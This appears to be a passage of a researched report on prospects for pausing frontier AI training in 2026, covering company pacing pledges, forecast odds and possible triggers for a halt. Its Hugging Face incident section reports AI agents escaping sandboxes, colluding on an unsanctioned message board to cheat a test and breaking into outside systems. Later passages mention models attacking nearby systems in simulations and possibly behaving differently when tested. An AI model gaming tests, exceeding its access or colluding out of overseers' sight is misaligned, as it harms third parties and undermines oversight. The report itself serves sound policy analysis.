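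Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

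Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. A company with outside evaluators can still train as fast as it likes, but its rivals have more reason to believe it if it says it has slowed down. The other two steps involve coordination, but even they would slow training rather than pause it. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress," Amodei wrote. He also noted that the lead over China would limit how far democratic countries could slow down.

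Berkowitz tracked the day's responses to the essay, which Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter but had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, joined in at 7 p.m. but warned that "the details need working through".

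Those details are most of what a coordinated pause would need. The four men did not settle how much slower progress should be or who would measure it, and there was no public agreement on what would happen if one company didn't slow down. Meta was not part of the exchange, although Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab had more computing power than SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. The endorsements do show that even leaders who refused to pause in 2023 were now willing to say publicly that progress was too fast. That makes it easier for any one of them to propose a specific limit, but the others wouldn't have to accept it.

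Anthropic's position on an actual pause is less clear. Axios described a June blog post by the company as a call for a global pause, while Fortune reported that Anthropic would favour one only if its domestic and foreign rivals stopped too. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last of these.

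These statements are compatible if Amodei thinks the conditions for a global pause will not be met. Even so, the head of a leading developer has publicly opposed the kind of agreement that a coordinated pause would require him to sign. He seems much more likely to support an agreement to limit the pace.

### Sacks's dare and what followed

Late on 12 September, David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or a manipulation timed for the election season. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. For example, established AI companies might welcome expensive safety requirements that start-ups can't afford.

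Berkowitz offers a less conspiratorial commercial motive. The midterm elections were 51 days away and some legislators were demanding action, so a public commitment to safety may have been the industry's best chance of avoiding a crackdown with terms set by others.

OpenAI had already suspended training once before Sacks posted his dare, and it did so again within two weeks. But the second suspension followed a security failure, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would slow down when nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic took the first of Amodei's three steps by bringing in embedded evaluators. Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. He stressed that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

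Anthropic's delay is therefore the better response to the dare, and Amodei announced it nearly four weeks after the midterms, which doesn't fit the idea of an election stunt. The delay is weaker evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. A company might accept a short delay if it helped bring about rules that hurt its competitors for years, and the essay announcing the delay also outlined new legislation. Amodei's proposal would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI systems could improve their successors, and pace the frontier as a whole. Fixed costs such as audits could burden smaller companies most. But a speed limit on self-improvement would mainly restrict the leaders, including Anthropic, which makes it a strange proposal from a company that only wants to protect its position.

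All the known delays came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies Sacks named. Musk and Hassabis had endorsed the same essay on the same day, but neither had made a commitment on behalf of his own company.

### How much time Anthropic's delay could buy

Anthropic postponed the run from November until at least January, a delay that StanislavKrym's headline puts at six weeks. Outsiders can't verify the company's claim that pretraining would otherwise have started in November. A shortage of chips or an unfinished design could also explain the delay, as they could the gaps between releases after 2023. This time, though, Anthropic has publicly given a reason, and evaluators working inside the company might be able to confirm it.

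The size of the six-week delay can be judged against the speed of AI progress. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Six weeks is about 1.38 months, or 0.38 of a doubling (1.38 ÷ 3.6). Since 2^0.38 is about 1.3, a model that would have managed 35-hour tasks on a given date would manage 27-hour tasks instead.

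That estimate assumes that all progress at Anthropic stops for six weeks, but the company has delayed only pretraining. Its researchers can still improve existing models through post-training and prepare a better design for the postponed run. If progress continues at half the usual pace as a result, the effective delay is three weeks, or about 0.2 of a doubling, which turns the 35-hour model into a 31-hour one.

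The effect on the industry could be smaller still, because a unilateral delay by Anthropic holds back the frontier only until its nearest rival catches up. That could be up to six weeks if Anthropic has a six-week lead, but only two weeks if a rival is two weeks behind. Since American developers are so close in capability, a delay of this length may put Anthropic behind a rival while hardly changing what the world's most capable model can do.

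OpenAI's suspensions were similar in size. By the same calculation, the two-week stop comes to about 0.13 of a doubling, the month lost on the largest run to about 0.3, and the September stop to 0.1 at most. These figures can't be added because the two-week stop fell within the month that the largest run lost.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule for models that have finished training. When a new model "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei presented the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The rule does not restrict training, and researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait.

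The time researchers lose by waiting depends on how much the new model would have sped up their work. If it makes research *s* times as fast as its predecessor does, 14 days of work with the old model would have taken 14 ÷ *s* days with the new one, so they lose 14 × (1 − 1/*s*) days. They lose a little over two days if the new model raises their speed by 20%, and more than nine if it triples their speed.

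The rule has little effect while each model is only a modest improvement on the last, and becomes more restrictive as self-improvement accelerates, but it delays each model by at most 14 days. If AI systems became able to build their successors in a few days, a fixed wait would be the main limit on Anthropic's pace. The company would then be under great pressure to shorten the wait, and could do so because the commitment is voluntary. A rival without such a rule would gain up to 14 days on Anthropic with every generation of models.

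### OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They still thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. They thought every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

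Altman and Brockman wrote that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This goes further than the usual worry that an AI might have harmful goals. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They also proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

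Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the two principles as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism has some merit, since a limit that rises whenever developers feel more confident may never stop them. Downes also notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity as a measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower score is better. Developers can track it during training, so in principle they could stop a run as it approached a limit. But perplexity would probably miss much of the progress that now comes from post-training, which can make a model better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting text.

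The safeguard requirement comes closer to a coordinated pause than anything else the companies did or proposed in 2026. If all the leading developers adopted the same thresholds and one threshold proved too dangerous to cross, they would all have to stop there, much as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, until someone showed that the safeguards were good enough. Who judges the safeguards is the crucial choice. If each developer judges its own, the most confident one will continue and the others will feel pressure to follow. A shared auditor could stop them all at once, but the companies would first have to give it that power, which they had not done by early December.

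## What odds have forecasters and prediction markets given?

Forecasters have mostly thought a coordinated pause unlikely. Published odds on an international halt range from 1% to 23%, with the highest figure being for a halt by the end of 2033. Odds on a safety pause by a single company range from 0.1% to 40%. Differences in question wording and deadlines explain much of that spread, and some of the market prices come from fewer than ten people.

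### A pause by one company

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) opened in March 2024 and ran to the end of 2025. It would resolve yes if any of the three companies announced a pause on all training runs above a certain size. Around October 2024, 82 forecasters put the chance at 5%. The figure later fell to 2.5%, then to 0.1% by about November 2025, with 133 forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), a page that also lists related questions. None of the companies announced such a pause before the deadline.

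Much of the fall occurred because less time remained. If a pause is equally likely in every month, a 5% chance with 15 months left shrinks to about 0.5% with six weeks left. The forecasters ended at 0.1%, so they had also become somewhat more doubtful, but that figure was never their estimate for 2026. OpenAI first suspended training almost seven months after the question closed. Even an earlier suspension might not have counted, because OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on particular models, not every run above a stated size.

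Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, ran a copy of the question that would take its result from Metaculus. In about May 2025 the copy, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, stood at 12% with 57 traders, more than double the highest of these Metaculus figures. The two forecasts should have agreed because they covered the same event and deadline, but a trader who believed Metaculus could have won only play money by betting against the Manifold price. A gap of several percentage points between the platforms is therefore weak evidence of real disagreement.

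In an older question, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, Metaculus users jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 after detecting dangerous capabilities in it. The answer was no for all three. In a linked pair of forecasts, 28 people on Metaculus put the chance of such a pause at 3% if a language model passed a test of autonomous replication and adaptation (the ability to acquire resources, copy itself and keep running without human help), and at 1% if none did. No model passed in time, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast and resolved the second as no.

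Markets open in 2026 gave higher odds on looser terms. Kalshi's contract on a pause by any of four companies stood at 10% on 3 June, according to ClearMarket's price-tracking page *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026). Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed 13% for the same contract at about the same time. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* stood at 25%. The highest figure came on 10 October, when Polymarket posted a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

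| Source | Event | Date of forecast | Forecasters or money | Odds | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus | Training paused over a dangerous capability before 2025, if a model passes the replication test | 2023 | 28 forecasters | 3% | Annulled |
| Metaculus | The same, if no model passes | 2023 | 28 forecasters | 1% | No |
| Metaculus | OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announces a pause on all runs above a certain size before 2026 | October 2024 | 82 forecasters | 5% | No announcement |
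| Metaculus | The same | Late 2024 or 2025 | 85 forecasters | 2.5% | No announcement |
| Manifold | The same | May 2025 | 57 traders | 12% | No announcement |
| Metaculus | The same | November 2025 | 133 forecasters | 0.1% | No announcement |
| Manifold | OpenAI voluntarily pauses capabilities research before 2027 | February 2025 | Not given | 16% | OpenAI suspended part of its training twice in 2026 |
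| Manifold | A very large technology company pauses or limits AI development before 2027 | 2026 | 3 traders | 25% | OpenAI's steps may qualify |
| ClearMarket, for Kalshi | xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses any AI research, training or development before 2027 | 3 June 2026 | $4 in 24 hours | 10% | OpenAI's suspensions fit the wording |
| Solflare, for Kalshi | The same | Early June 2026 | Not given | 13% | OpenAI's suspensions fit the wording |
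| 24/7 Wall St., for Polymarket | Anthropic pauses AI training by 31 October 2026 | 10 October 2026 | Not given | 40% | Anthropic announced a pretraining delay on 30 November |

### Thin trading and loose rules

Kalshi's market had very little trading. On 3 June, ClearMarket recorded $4 of trades in the previous 24 hours. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*, which keeps a copy of the market page from 26 February, shows $27,258 traded since the contract opened in December 2024, or about $63 a day. ClearMarket's total in June was lower, at about $5,000. A running total can't shrink, so the two sources must count differently. Probably one values each contract at its $1 payout and the other at the price paid. On either count, someone with a few hundred dollars could have moved the price, so the gap between 10% and 13% in early June may mean nothing.

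Kalshi bars trading by employees of the four AI companies and the New York Times, and by anyone else with relevant private information. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning in late July and announced it on 18 August. So for about three weeks the event had arguably happened, but nobody who knew about it could legally bet on it.

The rules were also hard to apply. According to the Longterm Wiki copy of the market page, Kalshi verifies the outcome from the New York Times. Traders were therefore in effect betting on whether the newspaper would publish a certain kind of article, according to the wiki's summary. The contract terms that Kalshi filed also accept releases from the companies themselves, so an announcement by OpenAI would be enough under those terms but not under a strict reading of the market page.

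One trader, quinz, complained in January 2026 that the question was "so weird" because safety concerns hold up development and releases all the time. Taken literally, the contract should perhaps have paid out within weeks of opening. It was still trading in June 2026, so Kalshi was evidently waiting for something more formal than the wording required. A price of 10% therefore reflected guesses about both what the companies would do and what Kalshi would accept. OpenAI then did something that fits the contract's wording. That doesn't prove the price was wrong, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

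Manifold's 25% is even weaker evidence. Only three people had traded, and a delayed product release would count under the rules, even though it isn't a pause in training. The company must also have a market capitalisation above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. OpenAI is private, so its suspensions might count only if its private valuation is treated as a market capitalisation.

Polymarket's 40% covered only three weeks, which is about a 16% chance of a pause each week if spread evenly. At that rate, a pause would be almost certain within six months. Kalshi's 10% in June covered four companies instead of one, but it was spread over 30 weeks, or about 0.35% a week. OpenAI had suspended training twice in the meantime, which gave traders a reason to raise their estimates. But a rate more than 40 times as high suggests that they expected a particular announcement from Anthropic,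 or that the rules counted very small pauses.

24/7 Wall St. treated the price as a warning to investors, arguing that a training pause "of any duration" would hit suppliers of chips and power. But a yes on Polymarket could have had almost no effect on those suppliers, because a company that stops one run for a week still needs its chips for customers and other research. Anthropic did delay a pretraining run that had been due to start in November, but it announced the delay a month after the market's deadline, so an October bet on that delay would have lost.

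### Joint commitments by several companies

Few forecasts concern an industry-wide halt. The closest is the Metaculus question on whether, before 2026, three or more frontier developers would issue a joint statement committing to constrain their AI's capabilities. The companies could issue such a statement without pausing, by promising to limit one dangerous ability while they continue training.

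Even so, forecasters thought it unlikely. An earlier copy of the Metaculus page shows 10% from 58 forecasters. By November 2025 the figure was 0.5%, after a drop of 2.3 percentage points in one week. The question had stayed open after May 2024, when 16 AI companies promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they had set, so a conditional promise of that kind was evidently not enough to resolve it.

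A small group gave much higher odds in spring 2023, at a two-day workshop that Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held for about 20 professional forecasters and AI specialists. Their median forecast was a 50% chance that three of the largest developers would jointly commit to constrain "capabilities development or deployment" before 2027. The workshop's question had a deadline a year later than the Metaculus question, and its wording was looser because a limit on deployment would count. Only five or six people answered each workshop question on average, and the Future of Life Institute had just organised the pause letter.

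With less than a month left, no such statement had appeared. The company leaders who endorsed pacing on 12 September 2026 wrote separately and made no specific commitments. Forecasters had thought a specific pledge unlikely. In about July 2026, the Metaculus question *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?* stood at 10%.

| Source | Event | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Odds | What happened |
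| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus workshop | Three of the largest developers jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | Spring 2023 | 5 or 6 | 50% | No statement by early December 2026 |
| Metaculus | Three or more frontier developers jointly commit to constrain capabilities before 2026 | Late 2024 or 2025 | 58 | 10% | No statement |
| Metaculus | The same | November 2025 | 59 | 0.5% | No statement |
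| Metaculus | The head of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet commits to specific limits on its AI's autonomy before 2027 | July 2026 | 96 | 10% | Deadline 31 December 2026 |

### Government limits and treaties

Participants in the Metaculus workshop also gave a 15% chance that by 2027 the United States would restrict the compute allowed in training runs, and a 16% chance that by 2030 it would sign a treaty with China requiring both countries to be open about large runs. Such a treaty wouldn't stop any training, but verifying a halt would probably require something like it.

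Participants put the chance of American compute restrictions by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first and 10% if not. To count as moderate, a disaster only had to lead a head of state, a minister or another senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Participants thought such a catastrophe was 80% likely by 2030, but their other forecasts are consistent only if the chance of one before 2025 was 25% or less. They put restrictions by 2027 at 15%, and restrictions by 2025 could not be more likely than that.

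Manifold's traders have bet on a halt itself. In February 2025 the questions listed beside *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* included one on whether an international pause on large runs would be in effect on 1 January 2028, at 5%. Another, on a global pause brought about by regulation by 2025, stood at 1%. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, which gives governments until the end of 2033, stood at 23% in about March 2026. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.)

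The 5% and the 23% are closer than they look because they cover periods of different lengths. Spread evenly over those periods, the first is a little under 2% a year and the second a little over 3%. The terms also differ. A pause that began in 2026 and collapsed in 2027 would not count for the first question but could count for the second. The 2033 question requires a formal agreement or coordinated policy with serious enforcement, but a ban on deploying frontier systems would count even if training continued. Only nine people had traded on it, using play money, and it won't pay out until 2034 unless a moratorium comes first.

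In early July 2026, Polymarket traders gave a 31% chance that the US government would remove public access to another Anthropic model that year, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. Traders can thus take forceful government action against an AI company seriously, but this contract concerned access to models, not training. Removing public access to a finished model is closer to postponing a release than to halting training.

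| Source | Event | Date of forecast | Forecasters or money | Odds | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus workshop | US requires reports of large training runs by 2026 | Spring 2023 | 5 or 6 forecasters | 15% | Ordered in October 2023, later revoked |
| Metaculus workshop | US restricts training compute by 2025, with and without a moderate catastrophe first | Spring 2023 | 5 or 6 forecasters | 30% and 10% | No restriction |
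| Metaculus workshop | US restricts training compute by 2027 | Spring 2023 | 5 or 6 forecasters | 15% | No restriction by early December 2026 |
| Metaculus workshop | US enforces firmware that tracks how chips are used by 2028 | Spring 2023 | 5 or 6 forecasters | 7% | Open |
| Metaculus workshop | US and China sign a treaty on openness about large runs by 2030 | Spring 2023 | 5 or 6 forecasters | 16% | Open |
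| Manifold | Global pause through government regulation by 2025 | February 2025 | Not given | 1% | No pause |
| Manifold | International pause on large runs in effect on 1 January 2028 | February 2025 | Not given | 5% | Open |
| Manifold | International moratorium on frontier AGI development by the end of 2033 | March 2026 | 9 traders | 23% | Open |
| Orrery, for Polymarket | US government removes public access to another Anthropic model in 2026 | July 2026 | $10,400 | 31% | Deadline 31 December 2026 |

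### Can forecasters who underestimated AI predict the response to it?

Forecasters have a poor recent record on AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of events. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and the public underestimated it too. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

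The worst miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

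Some forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. Respondents expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, and the best result was 40.7%. Their one clear miss was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where they expected 62% and models reached 82%. Todd, by contrast, forecast in 2025 that FrontierMath scores would reach only 32% by the end of 2026. Most members of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, expected even lower scores, but models had passed 90% by September 2026. Accuracy depended heavily on which forecasters were asked and how far ahead they had to look.

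None of this directly tests anyone's ability to predict a pause. The chance of a pause depends partly on what AI does and partly on how companies and governments react, and people can be wrong about the first while judging the second well. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance of a serious AI incident next year, a 10% chance that a coordinated halt follows one, and no chance of a halt otherwise, for an overall estimate of 2%. If the true chance of an incident is 60%, the estimate should have been 6%, which is three times as high but still makes a halt unlikely.

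The conditional forecasts allow a rough check on that reasoning. The Metaculus forecasters thought a model that passed the replication test would raise the chance of a company pause from 1% to 3%. The workshop participants thought a moderate catastrophe would raise the chance of American compute restrictions from 10% to 30%. Both groups expected the alarming development to triple the chance of a response but still leave it unlikely. Correcting for their having underestimated AI would therefore at most triple their overall estimates, unless they also misjudged how people would react.

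There is some reason to trust forecasters on how the world will react to AI progress. Todd points out that most of them correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far, so they did not assume that fast progress in the laboratory would bring fast change outside it. Superforecasters also earned their reputation on geopolitics, and whether the United States and China will jointly pause AI training is a more typical question for them than what score a model will get on a benchmark.

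Workshop participants gave only a 15% chance that the United States would require reports of large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reports within about six months, though the order did not last. Participants also gave a 50% chance of a joint commitment by the developers, but none had been made by early December 2026. They underestimated what government would do and probably overestimated the companies. Each estimate came from only five or six people, so this is weak evidence of a general bias, but it does not support raising all the odds of a pause because forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

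## What events could trigger a halt?

Five kinds of event could plausibly trigger a halt. A developer might lose control of a model, attackers might use AI to do severe damage, a model's test results might suggest that it is dangerous, AI might start improving itself very quickly, or a developer's own staff might decide that the work is unsafe. No event has yet made rival developers stop together, but in 2026 OpenAI suspended some training after losing control of a model, and restricted work on another because of its test results.

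| Trigger | Who would probably notice first | Who could call a halt | What happened in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | The developer or the victim | The developer | OpenAI suspended part of its training |
| Severe attack aided by AI | Victims and police | Governments | Agencies issued warnings |
| Dangerous test results | The developer or an auditor | The developer, unless an agreement or law gives someone else the power | OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model |
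| Rapid self-improvement | The developer's researchers | The developer, or a government that knows about it | Amodei proposed slower progress |
| Staff alarm | Employees | Managers under pressure from them | Staff at two companies debated stopping |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. The AI agents taking the test worked in sandboxes, isolated computers that should have kept them off the internet. Some got online anyway, and from 9 to 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

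Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated, and METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The contractor, Greenblatt (2026), wrote in a summary of the same title that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody had told them to attack anyone. By OpenAI's account, most already had the right answers but had inferred from a published paper that the scoring software would reject answers found by cheating. OpenAI's version of the software didn't check for this, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

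The harm was small. Most of the 17,600 recorded actions failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with public models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) counts five customer datasets among the material the agents reached. Amodei called the economic damage "minimal", but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

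OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Engineers repaired the affected system and the tests resumed. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert three days later. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two intrusions on 20 July and told the public the next day.

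OpenAI itself then decided to stop the tests, lock away the internal model's weights and suspend some reinforcement learning. It also extended its automated monitoring, which it believes would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule makes brief stops to individual runs more likely, but it doesn't bind any other company.

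METR's three investigators spent a total of only six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the part of their report that beSpacific (2026) reposted. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the planned repairs from the investigation. Their work is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but not of whether OpenAI had repaired enough to restart training in August.

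### The attacks that did not lead to a halt

Cyberattacks caused far larger losses that autumn. In late October, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026).

Attacks also became more common. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) links many of the breaches to AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled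 campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). None of this led a government or a developer to halt training.

OpenAI stopped in July, but nobody stopped in the autumn, when the losses were larger. Attribution explains this difference better than the amount of harm does. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done and publicly accepted responsibility. If it had kept quiet, Hugging Face might still think that unknown criminals had attacked it, and the incident would probably have ended in a security warning. In the Binance case, investigators blamed a hostile state, and the hijacked AI tool belonged to Binance itself. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the other steps in the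 attack needed no AI.

OpenAI could also deal with its problem alone, since it controlled the model, the test and the computers. No developer had such control over the autumn attacks. The British agency said attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. A halt to frontier training would not remove a model that criminals had already downloaded. The agency also thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, so governments had an easier remedy than a halt.

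Even a much worse attack might not lead to a halt. Suppose criminals shut down the hospitals of a large city using a model that Halden, an invented developer, sells online. Police trace the attack to Halden's customers within days, and the government demands action. The obvious response is to withdraw the model or restrict who can use it, while Halden continues to train the next one. Officials would have a reason to stop training only if they believed that the next model would be more dangerous and that Halden couldn't keep it from criminals. Deaths would make them more willing to act, but they would still need to connect the attack to future training.

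### Dangerous results in tests

Tests could trigger a halt before anyone is hurt. This was the idea behind the 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, which has five steps:

1. A developer or an outside auditor tests a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to develop biological weapons.
2. If the model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models too.
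4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. The other developers strengthen their own where necessary.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

Their four versions differ mainly in who has the power to start and end a pause.

| Version | Who notifies rivals | Who decides when work resumes | What makes developers comply |
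| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | The developer, by publishing its results | Each developer | Public pressure and whistleblowers |
| Pausing agreement | The developer whose model failed | The developers together | Penalties in a contract |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor's access to the models |
| Legal requirement | The regulator | The regulator | Fines and powers to investigate |

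Alaga and Schuett found the mutual auditor especially promising because one organisation would apply the same tests to everyone. They doubted that developers would sign a binding agreement among themselves, and noted that any developer who signed could still pay the penalty and continue. They left open how dangerous a result must be to count as a failure, and which other models are similar enough to the failed one that work on them should stop too. These gaps matter because the leading company loses most from a pause, while a company that is behind might want to trigger one to catch up.

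"Coordinated Pausing", a 2023 paper, described ARC Evals as the only organisation that could act as the mutual auditor. ARC Evals is now METR, and by November 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to admit its evaluators. This makes the proposal more practical, but neither company has said that METR may order it to stop.

OpenAI went through most of the five steps by itself in August 2026. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. Under its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches that level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model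 delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over its hacking ability. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level but judged its safeguards good enough for release.

Rivals could read the announcement, but none is known to have stopped work because of it. OpenAI judged its own safeguards, relying partly on simulations in which a model could attack nearby systems instead of solving its task. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident had reasoned at length about how OpenAI was scoring them. If Astra could tell that it was being tested, it may not behave as well in real work.

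No leading developer appears to have a safety framework that commits it to stop when a rival's model fails. OpenAI's framework concerns its own models, and Axios reported that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause alone, which makes restraint depend more on what competitors do. If a test at one company revealed a serious danger today, the others would have to decide at that point whether to stop.

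### Evidence of rapid self-improvement

Company leaders have discussed recursive self-improvement more than any other trigger, but there may never be a clear moment to decide on a halt because of it. Amodei, who cited it as a reason to slow down, wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer. Other companies could see similar evidence in their own research and do nothing, because no rule defines what pace is too fast.

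OpenAI's framework comes closest to such a rule. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the critical level for self-improvement if it produces an improvement the size of a new model generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But if it waited three months to confirm the pace, it would have built about three new generations before halting. The framework also has an earlier indicator, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, though staff could argue for a long time about whether an agent had met it.

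Evidence of rapid self-improvement would also be inside the company. Outsiders might see only that new models were arriving sooner, as METR's measurements of time horizons already suggest. A developer that confirmed rapid self-improvement would know that the danger had increased and that the company might soon be far ahead of everyone else. This could lead a cautious company to stop, but an ambitious one to keep the discovery quiet. Embedded evaluators may be the only outsiders able to report it.

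### Alarm among developers' staff

Employees often know about problems months before the public does, and companies can't easily replace them. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him, and he was back within days. Staff could make the same threat to stop a training run if enough of them agreed.

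Signs of such alarm had appeared by late 2026. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others said training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

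Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect customers from dangerous models but allow development to continue, possibly with less outside attention. The Hugging Face incident began with an internal model, so withholding its release would not have prevented the incident.

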